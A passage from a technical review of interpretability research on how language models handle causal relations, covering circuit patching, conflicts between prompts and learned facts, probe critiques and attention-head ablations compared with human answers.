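Miao and Kan provide some of this comparison. They studied discourse relations, the relations between clauses or sentences that linguists label as reason, result, contrast, example and so on. Their prompts offer the model two endings for a sentence and ask it to choose:

- "Bob is hungry, so" (answer: "he goes to the canteen")
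- "Bob is hungry, but" (answer: "the canteen is closed")

The first clause and one of the endings in each item come from text that linguists had annotated, mainly newspaper articles. GPT-4o-mini wrote the other ending to fit a different connective. The dataset has 27,754 items, and the main analysis covers 13 relations, including reason ("because") and result ("so"). One of the researchers checked 40 items by hand and found no errors.

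GPT-2 medium could not do this task at first. After training on the format alone, it was right on 46 per cent of the original items and 58 per cent of the altered ones. Miao and Kan then trained it on half of the newspaper items, which raised both scores to 80 per cent. The circuits they found may therefore be partly a product of that training, which would make them weaker evidence of what the model had learned from ordinary text.

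For each relation, Miao and Kan ranked the model's connections by attribution patching, then patched the most important ones from the run with the original connective into the run with the altered one. Patching about 200 connections, or 0.2 per cent of the total, was enough to reach a score of about 90 per cent. The same number of random connections scored almost zero. The circuit for the John and Mary task, another comparison, levelled off at about 50 per cent.

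The 50 per cent is a better result than it sounds. The score is the patched logit difference divided by that of the source run, so it starts far below zero. On average, the model preferred the original ending by 7.07 in the source runs and the other ending by 6.59 in the base runs. An unpatched base run therefore scores about −93 per cent. On a scale where the base run is 0 and the source run is 1, the two circuits compare roughly as follows:

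discourse circuit: (0.9 × 7.07 + 6.59) / (7.07 + 6.59) = 0.95

name circuit: (0.5 × 7.07 + 6.59) / (7.07 + 6.59) = 0.74

Patching the connections that the model uses to pick out a name moved the model about three-quarters of the way to the other ending. The two kinds of circuit share only about 20 connections, so the name circuit's effect must come largely through connections they don't share. One possible explanation is that the prompt already contains both endings, so the model chooses one partly by copying it.

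### Whether the circuits transfer

The discourse circuits found using newspaper articles transferred well to other written and spoken English. With about 200 connections, they worked almost as well as circuits found using those other texts directly. Chat messages between players of a board game were harder, and the first 100 connections scored only 50 per cent.

Miao and Kan also applied each relation's circuit to the other 12 relations. Any two circuits shared between 80 and 120 of their top 200 connections, but the size of the overlap did not predict how well one circuit worked for the other relation (r = −0.007). They suggest that the overlaps vary too little in size to reveal a correlation. Either way, the result is a reason for caution about Bhattacharyya and Wein's percentages, because two conditions can share many connections without the connections being interchangeable.

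If GPT-2 medium had a mechanism specific to causal relations, we would expect the circuits for "because" and "so" to overlap more than those of other pairs. Miao and Kan merged the circuits of related relations, apparently by keeping the connections they had in common. Of the top 1,000 connections for each relation, reason ("because") and result ("so") shared 564, slightly fewer than concession ("however") and contrast ("by comparison"), which shared 568, and the relations for "then" and "previously", which shared 575. All 13 relations shared 137.

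The two causal relations were also among the harder ones. The circuits specific to reason and to result did no better than the merged circuit for both, and Miao and Kan suspect that the specific circuits had overfitted their 32 samples.

The data also contain a surface pattern. The instructions to GPT-4o-mini recommended "negation or contrastive signal" for endings that express a comparison, and one ending it wrote after "but" is "most other employees were not granted any wage increase". A model trained on such items could learn to match "but" with endings that contain "not" without knowing anything about pay.

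### Connectives and compatible clauses

Each set of patching results is compatible with a rule that uses no knowledge of particular causes.

| Experiment | What differs between the runs | A rule that would be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | A place, action or object | Prefer words that often occur together |
| Bhattacharyya and Wein, main figures | "So" or "yet" | "So" goes with "able", "yet" with "unable" |
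| Bhattacharyya and Wein, appendix | Whether the clause contains "not" | Switch the answer for "yet" and again for "not" |
| Miao and Kan | The connective | Match the connective to the style of the ending |

The evidence is strongest for the processing of connectives. In Llama, information about the preceding clause reaches the connective by the early to middle layers, and by about layer 15 the last token has enough information to determine the answer. In GPT-2 medium, a few hundred connections carry most of the effect of changing the connective. The attention heads that Lee and colleagues found respond to whether two clauses are compatible, which is closer to causal knowledge, but the compatible clauses they used also contain words that often appear together.

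None of these experiments locates the knowledge that studying helps people pass exams or that hungry people look for food. Swapping the connective could not have located it. Lee and colleagues did vary the events, and their experiment would be the easiest to extend. One could patch heads 8.8, 10.0 and 11.2 between "Lena found her pen, so she began to" and the same sentence with "book" instead of "pen", then repeat this with "and" instead of "so". This would take only six patched runs per pair of sentences. A larger effect with "so" than with "and" would be the first sign that these heads respond to the causal relation.

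## Separating evidence in the prompt from learned common knowledge

The connective experiments could not locate learned knowledge about causes, because the model had the same knowledge in both runs. A conflict test uses a prompt that contradicts this knowledge. For example, the prompt might state that smoking prevents lung cancer and then ask whether smoking causes it. The model would answer "no" if it followed the prompt and "yes" if it followed its training, so the experimenter can look for activations that match each answer.

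| The prompt states | Question | Answer from the prompt | Answer from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking causes lung cancer | Does smoking cause lung cancer? | Yes | Yes |
| Smoking prevents lung cancer | Does smoking cause lung cancer? | No | Yes |
| Smoking causes lung cancer | Does smoking prevent lung cancer? | No | No |
| Smoking prevents lung cancer | Does smoking prevent lung cancer? | Yes | No |

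If smoking is the only example, the answer learned in training is "yes" whenever the question contains "cause", so a probe could predict the answer from that word. The test therefore also needs links that people know to be preventive, such as vaccination and measles. Even then, an activation that matches the learned answer rather than the evidence in the prompt could carry a stored causal fact or only a word association, since contrary evidence does not distinguish the two.

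### Facts against contrary statements

In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) ran this kind of test on facts that aren't about causes. A typical prompt is "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by", which a model can complete with "Apple" from training or "Google" from the prompt. Jin and Harrasse explain in *Towards a Causal Mechanistic Understanding of Language Models* that the idea came from a contest for tasks on which larger models do worse. In the contest task, pi is redefined as 500 and the model must give its first digit.

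On 10,000 such prompts, GPT-2 small preferred the prompt's answer 96 per cent of the time. The larger Pythia-6.9B did so about 70 per cent of the time. To see where each answer came from, Ortu and colleagues used the logit lens, which applies the model's final matrix to the residual stream at an earlier layer. In GPT-2's early layers, "Apple" had its highest logit at the word "iPhone", and "Google" at the word "Google". Attention heads then carried most of this information to the last token.

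Two attention heads, 10.7 and 11.10, accounted for about 70 per cent of the total effect against the prompt's answer. They attend to "Google" and lower its logit, but do not raise the logit of "Apple". When the researchers multiplied these heads' attention to "Google" by five, changing only two of the model's 33,264 attention values, the model gave the learned answer in 50 per cent of cases instead of 4 per cent. However, multiplying by five can put the model into a state it never reaches by itself, since a weight of 0.5 becomes 2.5 and attention weights normally cannot exceed 1.

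*On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the main results and added a version in which the second sentence is a question ("What company developed iPhone?"). Its counts for GPT-2 small show how the two heads work.

| GPT-2 small, question version | Learned answer | Prompt's answer | Some other word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 2,158 | 2,171 | 0 |
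| Attention of the two heads multiplied by five | 2,751 | 175 | 1,403 |

The model gave the prompt's answer in 1,996 fewer cases, but gave the learned answer in only 593 more. The remaining 1,403 cases moved to other answers, which had started at zero because the researchers kept only prompts on which the model gave one of the two answers. The heads suppress the word in the prompt, and the model gives the learned answer only if it was the next most likely word. In a causal conflict test, a head that restores "smoking causes cancer" could likewise be suppressing "prevents" without storing anything about smoking.

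The question version also affects how to interpret the 96 per cent. In that version, the unchanged model favoured the learned answer 49.8 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent when the prompt repeated the sentence. The two sets of prompts are not identical, but the large difference suggests that GPT-2 small was mostly completing a repeated sentence rather than applying a redefinition.

Dotsinski and colleagues also found problems in the original data. GPT-2 small had learned the fact in only 5,179 of the 10,000 cases, so nearly half had no clear conflict. More than half of the prompts were about vehicles or computers, and many of the product names contained the answer, as "Honda Aviator" does. The factual signal at the product name may therefore have come from words such as "Honda" in the name itself. In Llama 3.1 8B, the same kind of intervention raised the share of learned answers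 only from 15 to 22 per cent.

A head's role can also depend on how the prompt presents the contrary claim. Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, removed heads from Gemma-2b on questions about capital cities. Removing head 9.3 raised the probability of the prompt's answer by 0.13 when a single sentence contradicted the fact, but lowered it by 0.17 when a coherent paragraph supported the false claim. Two of the four heads with the largest effects in the first case had the opposite effect in the second. Heads found with "Redefine" prompts may therefore behave differently in a long causal story.

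### Causal Tongue-Tie

Ding and Zhang's *Causal Tongue-Tie*, published in May 2026, applies the conflict test to causal questions. It uses 80 anti-commonsense CLadder items, in which an unlikely event replaces a familiar cause or effect. The researchers ran the model once on each item and recorded both its "Yes" or "No" answer and the output of a linear probe on the residual stream at the last token. They trained the probe only on commonsense items.

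Ding and Zhang mention eight models in the main text but list nine in the full results, ranging from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The probe's accuracy was at least 0.969 on every model, while the accuracy of the models' stated answers ranged from 0.350 to 0.525. The probe also scored at least 0.919 at two layers that the researchers chose in advance, so picking the best layer does not explain the gap. Ding and Zhang conclude that the models encode the answer that the evidence supports but give the common-sense answer instead.

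| Model | Probe accuracy | Spoken accuracy | Share of "Yes" answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 0.994 | 0.475 | 100% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 0.994 | 0.500 | 70% |
| Qwen2.5, 32B | 0.994 | 0.487 | 19% |
| Qwen2.5, 72B | 1.000 | 0.500 | 93% |
| DeepSeek, 7B | 0.975 | 0.475 | 100% |

The models do not seem to have fallen back on common sense in their spoken answers, since doing so against the evidence would have made them wrong nearly every time, and they were right about half the time. Two of them answered "Yes" to every question and scored 0.475, the share of questions for which "Yes" is correct. In a separate run, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.500 on anti-commonsense items and 0.537 on commonsense items, where knowledge and evidence agree. Conflict with learned knowledge therefore seems to have had little effect on its accuracy. The anti-commonsense items may not produce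 much conflict anyway, since CLadder replaces events instead of reversing known causal links.

### What the probe may be reading

The probe and the model may not have been tested on the same question. The probe's accuracy of 0.994 is impossible with 80 items, because 79 correct answers give 0.988 and 80 give 1, but it fits 159 correct out of 160. An appendix describes training on 160 prompts, with 80 questions of the form "does c cause e?" and 80 reversed ones, "does e cause c?" So the probe's task was apparently to tell a question from its reversal, while the model had to answer the CLadder question itself.

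A probe could tell the two apart just by detecting whether the question names the events in the same order as the story. Ding and Zhang concede that their direction label is partly confounded with the format of the question. Some of their other results also suggest a shortcut. In Qwen-7B, the probe already scored 0.988 on commonsense items at layer 4 of 28, which seems early for a conclusion drawn from a whole story. In an older set of items for Qwen-14B, the probe accepted all 20 as direct causes, even though the two events in each item shared a common cause and neither affected the other.

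The control with random labels cannot rule this shortcut out. Each pair of events got a random label, and the question and its reversal shared that label. Word order was therefore useless to the control probes, but could still have helped the real one. The control probes averaged between 0.64 and 0.69 across the models, well above the 0.5 expected from guessing. The likely reason is that 13 of the 31 kinds of event pair appeared in both the training and test items. A probe that memorised those 13 and guessed the rest would score about

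13/31 × 1 + 18/31 × 0.5 = 0.71

so memorising the events is enough to explain the control scores. It isn't enough to explain the real probe's near-perfect score, which must come from something that differs between a question and its reversal.

Rewording the prompt gives mixed evidence about what the probes detect. Ding and Zhang wrote five versions of the prompt, trained a probe on each, and tested it on the others, where accuracy averaged 0.672. The probe trained on the original wording scored 0.838 on the passive version. If the passive puts the effect first, a rule based only on word order would not easily explain that score. But the probe trained on the passive version scored 0.500 on the original. The models may represent causal direction differently for each wording, or each probe may rely on a different cue.

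The commonsense probe also worked on CounterBench, a benchmark with invented words, where it scored 0.844 on direct links and 0.913 on chains at layer 24. At layer 16 it scored only 0.506 and 0.606, and the researchers chose layer 24 after seeing the results. Because the words are invented, the information the probe reads must come from the prompt. A high probe score on anti-commonsense items is therefore evidence about reading the prompt and provides little evidence about stored causal facts.

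### Erasing, moving and replacing the activation

Three interventions test whether the model uses this information. All were at layer 27 of Qwen-7B, its last layer (numbering starts at 0).

For the first, Ding and Zhang took commonsense questions and their reversals, subtracted one activation from the other in each pair, and found the direction v that best summarised the differences. They then removed this direction from the activation h:

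h_erased = h − (v · h) v

To measure the effect, they compared the model's next-token probabilities after a question (p) with those after its reversal (q), using the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

D = sum over tokens of p × ln(p / q)

If "Yes" and "No" are the only possible answers, and "Yes" has a probability of 60 per cent after one question and 40 per cent after the other, D is 0.6 × ln(1.5) + 0.4 × ln(0.667), or about 0.08. D is zero if the model gives the same probabilities after both questions.

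| What they removed | Change in divergence (30 pairs) |
|---|---|
| The fitted direction | −96.3% |
| A direction fitted to items with invented words | −31.7% |
| A random direction | +0.7% |
| Linearly readable information about the label | −21.6% |

Removing the fitted direction makes the model respond almost identically to a question and its reversal, so that direction matters for telling them apart. But the 96.3 per cent drop in divergence comes from commonsense pairs, the kind used to find the direction, not from pairs in which the prompt contradicts common sense. A drop this large is also unsurprising because only a normalisation step and the final matrix come after layer 27. Removing the main difference between two activations there leaves the model with nearly the same input for both answers. The drop also does not show that the answers became less accurate.

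The last row of the table fits poorly with the interpretation. If the model relied on what the probe reads, erasing all linearly readable information about the label should have had a large effect, but more than three-quarters of the divergence remained. The erasure method changes activations as little as possible, so it may have left other differences between the pairs intact.

The second intervention kept the direction but changed the activation's value along it. On 80 anti-commonsense items, setting this value to the average for commonsense items raised accuracy from 0.500 to 0.512, a net gain of one item. Moving the value two standard deviations further gave an accuracy of 0.487. Ding and Zhang report no detectable effect, and note that they could not reliably detect a change smaller than about ten percentage points with a sample of this size.

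The first of these tests was weak because the averages for commonsense items (26.25) and anti-commonsense items (24.09) were close. Since the direction distinguishes a question from its reversal, a more natural test would have been to insert the value from the reversed question and see whether the answer changed.

In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) found a single direction in one layer of each model they studied that switched the answer between the context and prior knowledge. They used pairs of prompts with the same false statement and question, but with an instruction either to ignore the context or to use only the context. After fine-tuning, versions of Llama-3.1, Mistral and Gemma-2 followed both instructions in 85 to 95 per cent of cases. The direction also worked in versions of the models without this fine-tuning.

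Minder and colleagues varied which source the model should trust, while Ding and Zhang varied the order of the events. So although Ding and Zhang's direction did not change the answers, that is no evidence that causal conflicts lack a switch between sources. Nobody knows yet whether the switch for false statements about capitals would also work for the claim that smoking prevents cancer.

In the third intervention, Ding and Zhang replaced the whole layer-27 activation at the last token. They copied activations from commonsense items that the model had answered correctly into 42 anti-commonsense items that it had answered wrongly. Nearly all the pairs had the same type of causal graph.

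| Activation copied in | Items corrected, out of 42 |
|---|---|
| The item's own | 0 |
| The item's own, plus the average difference between the pairs | 8 (19.0%) |
| From a random other item | 13 (31.0%) |
| From a matched commonsense item | 24 (57.1%) |

A patch at the last token after the final layer always makes the model give the other item's answer, whatever story is in the prompt. The model had answered all the matched items correctly, so the patch succeeds exactly when both items have the same correct answer. With yes-or-no questions, that should occur about half the time, which is consistent with the observed 57.1 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 43 to 71). The result therefore doesn't show that the model can use the right information once it is in place.

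The patch therefore does not show that the model had computed the right answer to the 42 items but failed to output it. A better test would take activations from the same story with its evidence reversed and patch them in at a middle layer, at the tokens that state the evidence. If the answer then changed to match the reversed evidence, the patch would have carried the causal relation from the source prompt, or at least the words that state it.

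### Controlled items and forced choices

Ding and Zhang base their claim mainly on a further set of items that they designed to separate direct causes from relationships that resemble them. The set has six families of 24 items. In two families, one event directly causes the other. In the other four, the events share a common cause, merely occur together, or are linked by a causal verb that conflicts with the stated evidence. One direct-cause family and one common-cause family have identical statistics, so only information about interventions can distinguish them.

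Qwen-14B answered "yes" to all 48 direct items and to none of the 96 others, and its probe was also right on every item. These items are good evidence that the model can work out from a prompt whether one event causes another, without relying on causal verbs. They are not evidence that the model has answers it cannot express, because it answered every item correctly. The gap between the probe and the model's answers appears only on the original items, where question format confounds the probe's label.

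The probe in this test read layer 48, the last layer of Qwen-14B, so it may just have picked up the answer the model was about to give. It also depended on the families used to train it. When the researchers left the two families with identical statistics out of training, the probe's accuracy on the direct one fell to 0.083, while the model's stated answers were still all correct.

Varying the answer format gives better support for the original account. On the anti-commonsense items, Qwen-7B correctly answered "yes" to "Did c cause e?" only 26.3 per cent of the time. It was right 71.3 per cent of the time when it had to express the direction with an arrow, and 98.8 per cent of the time when it had to choose between option A, "c → e", and option B, "e → c". Mistral-7B and larger Qwen models also did best with the two options. The models had evidently extracted the direction from the prompt,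 because they could report it in another format.

In the analysis of these choices, the correct option was always A, so a model that always picked A would get a perfect score. In another experiment, option A was "Yes, c causes e" and option B was "No, c does not cause e". A was again always correct, but Qwen-7B chose it less than 40 per cent of the time, so it does not pick A regardless of content. It might still pick A when uncertain, which could be tested by swapping the options on half the items.

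Choosing between two causal directions also differs from answering "yes" or "no" about one. A model that reads a story about ear shape and recovery from an illness can choose "ear shape → recovery" over "recovery → ear shape" even if it treats both as false. A yes-or-no question lets it reject the link altogether. It may also interpret the question as being about the real world, in which case "no" is reasonable.

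Conflict with common sense seems to explain little of this reluctance. Ding and Zhang tested a version of Qwen-7B without instruction training. It answered "yes" to the plain causal question on 31.2 per cent of the anti-commonsense items and only 38.8 per cent of the commonsense ones, although "yes" was always correct. When given two options, it was right every time on both kinds of item, so the wording of the question made far more difference than whether the story agreed with common sense.

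Including solved examples with written reasoning in the prompt also helped, raising Qwen-7B's rate of correct "yes" answers from 11.3 to 78.7 per cent on a stricter question about whether one event was the real cause of the other. The researchers attribute the gain to a general rule that the examples supplied, so the model may have learned from them how to interpret the question.

### Conflicts within memory

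Training text can also contradict itself, for example if some pages claim that coffee stunts growth and others deny it. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) distinguishes this intra-memory conflict from a conflict between the prompt and training. In an intra-memory conflict, the prompt contains no contrary statement, so both answers must come from what the model learned.

In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) created such conflicts by writing biographies of 2,000 fictional people, half of whom had a second biography with a different university or employer. They trained two copies of each of four models, one on all the biographies and the other on a version without the contradictions. A typical test prompt was "Niels Cavalli studies at University of".

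In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, the logit lens showed both copies becoming more certain of an answer up to about layer 40. After that, the copy without contradictions kept becoming more certain, while the other became less certain. The other three models showed the same pattern in their final layers.

The researchers then patched attention outputs at the last token from the copy without contradictions into the other copy. They counted how often the answer switched to the one the first copy had learned. They repeated the experiment with real facts that have changed over time or that people dispute.

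| Model | Best single layer: fictional / real | 30 heads chosen for each item: fictional / real | Heads shared across items: fictional / real |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 21.4% / 14.1% | 68.1% / 47.8% | 4.7% / 2.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 61.9% / 42.5% | 80.5% / 52.6% | 46.9% / 29.3% |
| OPT-2.7B | 66.5% / 30.3% | 97.8% / 61.1% | 33.1% / 16.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 58.6% / 27.4% | 92.1% / 35.4% | 51.5% / 14.2% |

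The shared heads, those that ranked among the top 30 for at least half the items, worked much less well than heads chosen separately for each item. Pham and colleagues take this as evidence against a single circuit that resolves every conflict. They suggest that different circuits retrieve the competing facts and the stronger signal determines the output. The comparison is fairest for Llama, where they patched 27 shared heads. For GPT-2 XL they patched only five, which could explain much of the drop. They acknowledge that a better search might still find a common circuit.

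The finding that conflicts "arise" in the final layers needs the same caution as the layer-27 patch, because a late attention output at the last token may already encode the university's name. The researchers did not patch any MLP blocks, nor did they patch at the person's name, where a model might retrieve facts about that person. For the real facts, even the copy without contradictions may have had both answers in its original training text.

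The fictional biographies do have an advantage over CLadder items because the experimenter knows exactly what the further training added. The same design would suit causal facts. One copy of a model could learn that zory causes gwet, and another could learn both that claim and its opposite, each from many differently worded texts. Patching activations between the copies at the word "zory", with the prompt unchanged, would then test for the stored link without evidence in the prompt affecting the result.

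## Separating causal structure from familiar content

Everyday questions about cause and effect combine a causal situation with particular objects, and a model may respond to either. Take this example:

"The soup is on the table. Ali turns on the stove. The soup gets ____" (answer: "colder")

Replacing "table" with "stove" changes the situation and makes the answer "warmer", while replacing "soup" with "stew" changes only an object and leaves the answer the same. An experimenter can patch in each attention head's activations from both altered prompts, see which patch changes the output more, and then ablate the heads that respond most to each kind of change.

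Studdiford and Lupyan used this method in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, first posted in June 2026 and revised in October. They also gave their questions to people so they could investigate which attention heads make a model's answers resemble people's.

### The same questions for people and models

The 433 questions cover 11 categories, including changes in an object's state, changes in its position, and directions such as "north of" and "behind". Each has two answer choices. Some ask for an outcome, as above, and others ask for a cause: "The soup is on the ____. Ali turns on the stove. The soup gets colder." The researchers tested 46 models and 142 people. Each person answered 55 questions, so about 18 people answered each question.

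People were right 71 per cent of the time, DeepSeek-R1 90 per cent, GPT-5.2 87 per cent, and gemma-4-12b, a 12-billion-parameter Google model, 61 per cent. But gemma-4-12b tended to do worse on the same kinds of question that people did. Across the 22 combinations of category and question type, its average logit difference (right answer minus wrong answer) had a correlation of 0.89 with human accuracy. The table shows eight of the categories.

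| Category | Human accuracy | gemma-4-12b, logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| An action changes an object's state | 0.92 | 15.7 |
| An action moves an object | 0.88 | 12.0 |
| An action leaves the state unchanged | 0.79 | 2.7 |
| "In front of", "left of" and so on, distant places | 0.75 | 4.5 |
| An action leaves the position unchanged | 0.70 | −1.0 |
| "In front of", "left of" and so on, nearby objects | 0.67 | 1.3 |
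| Compass directions, distant places | 0.64 | −2.5 |
| Compass directions, nearby objects | 0.58 | −7.3 |

The soup questions show how much the wording matters. The model in the next table is an older relative, gemma-3-27b.

| Soup question | Right answer | People | gemma-3-27b, logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the stove: what happens? | warmer | 85% | 42.8 |
| On the table: what happens? | colder | 31% | −30.0 |
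| It gets warmer: where is it? | stove | 100% | 29.8 |
| It gets colder: where is it? | table | 95% | −15.8 |

The model ranks "warmer" or "stove" higher every time, which it could do just by associating stoves with heat. People's answers are harder to explain, because nearly everyone can work out that soup that gets colder must be on the table. When people have to predict the outcome, they may assume that Ali is about to heat the soup, since there would otherwise be little reason to mention the stove. In a second set of questions, which varied only the noun, 79 per cent of people were right about coffee on the table and less than 1 per cent about stew. Stew is more likely than coffee to end up on a stove, so the noun has some effect.

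Inattention does not seem to explain the errors. In a second group, people who saw a question again tended to repeat their mistake, and some defended it in writing. But the published answer key also contains mistakes. In one question, Mark starts north of Milwaukee and ends up northeast of it, so he must have gone east. The key gives "west", so the study marked 73 per cent of people wrong for a correct answer. The older gemma model also leaned towards "east", so this item counts as a shared error. A few such items could not produce a correlation of 0.89, but they may raise it.

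The most accurate models matched people less well. This is partly because a model that got everything right would have no variation to correlate with human accuracy. DeepSeek-R1 still showed some sign of the human pattern, since it tended to write longer reasoning on questions people found difficult.

### Scoring each head

Let LD be the logit difference for the original question. Each head gets two scores:

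abstraction score = LD(original) − LD(head patched from the "stove" version)

content score = LD(original) − LD(head patched from the "stew" version)

If LD falls from 1.0 to −1.0 with the "stove" patch and to 0.5 with the "stew" patch, the scores are 2.0 and 0.5. Studdiford and Lupyan wrote three versions of each kind for every question, averaged the scores, and ranked the heads by the difference between the two averages. Heads with relatively high content scores are "content-sensitive", and the others are "abstraction-sensitive". Content-sensitive heads tended to lie in earlier layers.

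These labels are less informative than they sound. A head that only associates "on the stove" with "warmer" would get a high abstraction score, because the score depends on whether the changed word affects the right answer. Showing that the head represents something abstract would also require it to respond to differently worded situations with the same structure, such as ice moved into a freezer.

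The published formula also keeps the sign of each change. Suppose a head responds only to the location but pushes towards the wrong answer, so that the "stove" patch raises LD by 2. Its abstraction score is −2 and its content score is 0. Subtracting the first from the second gives 2, which would rank the head among the content-sensitive ones. Using absolute values would avoid this error.

To cover 15 models, the researchers estimated the scores from each head's direct effect on the logits instead of running every patch. They report that these estimates closely match the effects of actual ablations. However, the method leaves out indirect effects, so a head that carries "table" to the final token for other heads to use could score close to zero.

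### Removing the heads

As a first test, the researchers trained probes on the heads' outputs to predict how many people would answer each question correctly. Probes on content-sensitive heads usually did better, explaining an extra 6 to 11 per cent of the variance. This advantage shrank to between 0.3 and 5 per cent once the researchers controlled for the category, the question type and simple word statistics. They trained each probe on every question except the one being predicted, so the training data could include a near-copy of that question with "box" in place of "painting".

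They then set the outputs of the top-ranked heads to zero at every token, starting with a few heads and going up to half of the model's heads. For comparison, they did the same to equal numbers of randomly chosen heads, with five random selections at each step. The table gives the average differences between removing top-ranked heads and removing random ones. The right-hand column is the sum of two differences that the paper reports separately.

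| Measure | Content-sensitive heads removed | Abstraction-sensitive heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with people, gemma-4-12b | −0.21 | −0.01 |
| Correlation with people, 15 models | −0.12 | +0.01 |
| Correlation with people, gemma-4-12b, only the noun varies | −0.61 | −0.16 |
| Logit difference, gemma-4-12b | +0.65 | +1.07 |
| Logit difference, 15 models | −0.26 | +0.01 |
| Logit difference, gemma-4-12b, only the noun varies | +3.40 | +6.59 |

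Removing content-sensitive heads made the models' answers less like people's, while removing abstraction-sensitive heads made little difference on the main questions. Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that content-sensitive mechanisms make the models' answers resemble people's.

The random heads are a weak comparison because they came from all layers, while content-sensitive heads are concentrated in the earlier ones. Removing an early head changes the input to every later layer, so removing content-sensitive heads might do more damage regardless of what information they carry. Removing up to half of the heads may also leave little of the model to study. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues, 2026) found that removing a random 16 per cent of heads from Llama-3.1-70B was typically enough to lower its accuracy from 71.5 per cent to below 50.

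### Matching people and being right

Even with a better comparison, a loss of similarity to people would not show which heads produce correct answers. In this invented example, abstraction-sensitive heads add 3 to the logit difference for every food, while content-sensitive heads add an amount that depends on the food.

| Food | From content heads | Full model | Without abstraction heads | Without content heads |
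|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | +2 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Tea | −1 | 2 | −1 | 3 |
| Soup | −4 | −1 | −4 | 3 |
| Stew | −7 | −4 | −7 | 3 |

The full model gets two of the four foods right. Removing the abstraction heads leaves only one right but doesn't change the correlation with people, because every value falls by the same amount. Removing the content heads makes all four answers right and eliminates the correlation. So we would expect the main finding about human similarity even if abstraction heads did all the correct reasoning and content heads produced only the errors.

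The questions that vary only the noun make this problem worse. Within each scenario, the model can match differences in human accuracy only by using information about the noun, so removing the heads that carry this information will almost certainly reduce the match.

The logit differences test correctness more directly, and they don't fit the invented example either. If abstraction-sensitive heads produced the correct answers, removing them should have lowered the logit difference more than removing random heads. In gemma-4-12b, removing them lowered it less than random removal did, and across the 15 models the two had almost the same effect. This supports the view that the heads labelled abstract contribute little to correct answers. But removing content-sensitive heads also harmed gemma-4-12b's correctness less than random removal did, so the heads that made this model resemble people were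 not the ones that contributed most to its correct answers.

The large gains in the table's last row probably do not reflect better reasoning. In all six scenarios of that set, the right answer is that the action did not have its usual effect, such as warming the soup or breaking the glass. Anything that weakens familiar associations, such as the one between stoves and heat, will therefore look like an improvement. Some heads labelled abstraction-sensitive may carry these associations, which would explain why removing them helped.

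On another task, Pinier and colleagues found a similar separation between resembling people and answering correctly. They had 17 models complete patterns such as AAABAAA (the answer is B) and compared each head's outputs with recordings of people's brain activity on the same patterns. A head's similarity to the brain recordings barely correlated with its effect on the right answer (0.017 on average). Removing the most brain-like heads lowered accuracy by at most 13 percentage points more than removing random heads did, compared with at most 43 points for heads chosen by their effect on the answer.

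### Is pattern matching a kind of reasoning?

Studdiford and Lupyan argue that people show content effects too, so treating these effects as proof that a model is matching patterns instead of reasoning, as critics often do, would imply that people do not reason either. They regard pattern matching as the normal way to reason about everyday events. Whether a bump breaks an object depends on what the object is and where it stands, so a reasoner who ignored such details would often do worse. When people need to ignore content, as in arithmetic or formal logic, they struggle and turn to diagrams or written procedures.

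In *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026) replaced most of the content words in English passages with nonsense and asked models to translate them back. Given the surrounding nonsense passage, a model translated "He dwushed a ghanc zawk" as "He dragged a spare chair". The original sentence was "He dragged a second chair", and it came from an unpublished text, so the model could not look it up. They argue that people and models learn patterns ranging from single words to abstract sentence templates, and that combining many of these patterns narrows down the meaning.

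This is good evidence that pattern matching can be sophisticated, but it makes the dispute harder to settle. If a sentence template counts as a pattern, an abstraction-sensitive head is matching patterns too, and the claim that models match patterns rules out very little, like the causal parrots conjecture. The nonsense passages also show models using structure without familiar words, which is a different ability from responding to words like "soup" and "stew".

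The opposing view is that a system can have a general competence but express it unevenly. Someone who gets the soup question wrong may still know that a stove does not heat soup on a table, and may show it when the question changes. Studdiford and Lupyan accept that the person can reflect and see the error, and that models contain some abstract information, but they argue that errors this consistent and predictable are more than lapses. However, consistency does not rule out the competence view, because the same misleading association could mask the knowledge every time.

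There is some evidence for such unused competence. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, studied seven relations between words, including cause and effect ("rain" and "wet"). They presented each relation as open-ended questions in English and in another language, and as multiple-choice questions. They then looked for heads whose outputs were similar whenever two prompts shared a relation, whatever the format, and compared them with the heads that most affected the answer in activation patching. In each of the four models, the two top-20 sets had between zero and four heads in common. *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (2025) had earlier found that more varied data did not help patching locate the heads with abstract information.

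Opiełka and colleagues could still influence the answer by amplifying the abstract heads. They added the heads' average output on prompts about opposites to a prompt that asked about "salty". The probability of "sweet" rose by 49 percentage points when the added output came from open-ended English prompts, 54 when it came from French ones and 35 when it came from multiple choice. Output from the heads selected by patching worked slightly better than the abstract heads' output when both came from English prompts, but it favoured French words when it came from French prompts and mainly raised the probability of an opening bracket when it came from multiple choice. Llama-3.1-70B therefore contained a usable representation of the relation that did not come from its most influential heads. This may not be hidden competence, because adding a vector shows only that the model can respond to it, and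 the model may never do so unaided. Causal relations may also behave differently from opposites.

### An ablation that could separate the two views

The test needs both locations for every food. Let LD now be the logit of "colder" minus the logit of "warmer", whichever is right:

location effect = LD(table) − LD(stove)

Suppose LD is −2 for stew on the table and −8 for stew on the stove. The location effect is 6, so the model distinguishes the two situations, but its preference for "warmer" is strong enough that it gives that answer both times. Raising both values by 5 would give 3 and −3, and both answers would be right.

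The experimenter would replace the outputs of the content-sensitive heads with their average over all the foods and both locations, then do the same with the abstraction-sensitive heads. This removes what distinguishes the prompts without setting anything to zero. The two views predict different results:

| Outputs replaced | General competence, unevenly expressed | Patterns tied to particular content |
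|---|---|---|
| Content-sensitive heads | The location effect remains, and stew behaves more like coffee | The location effect shrinks |
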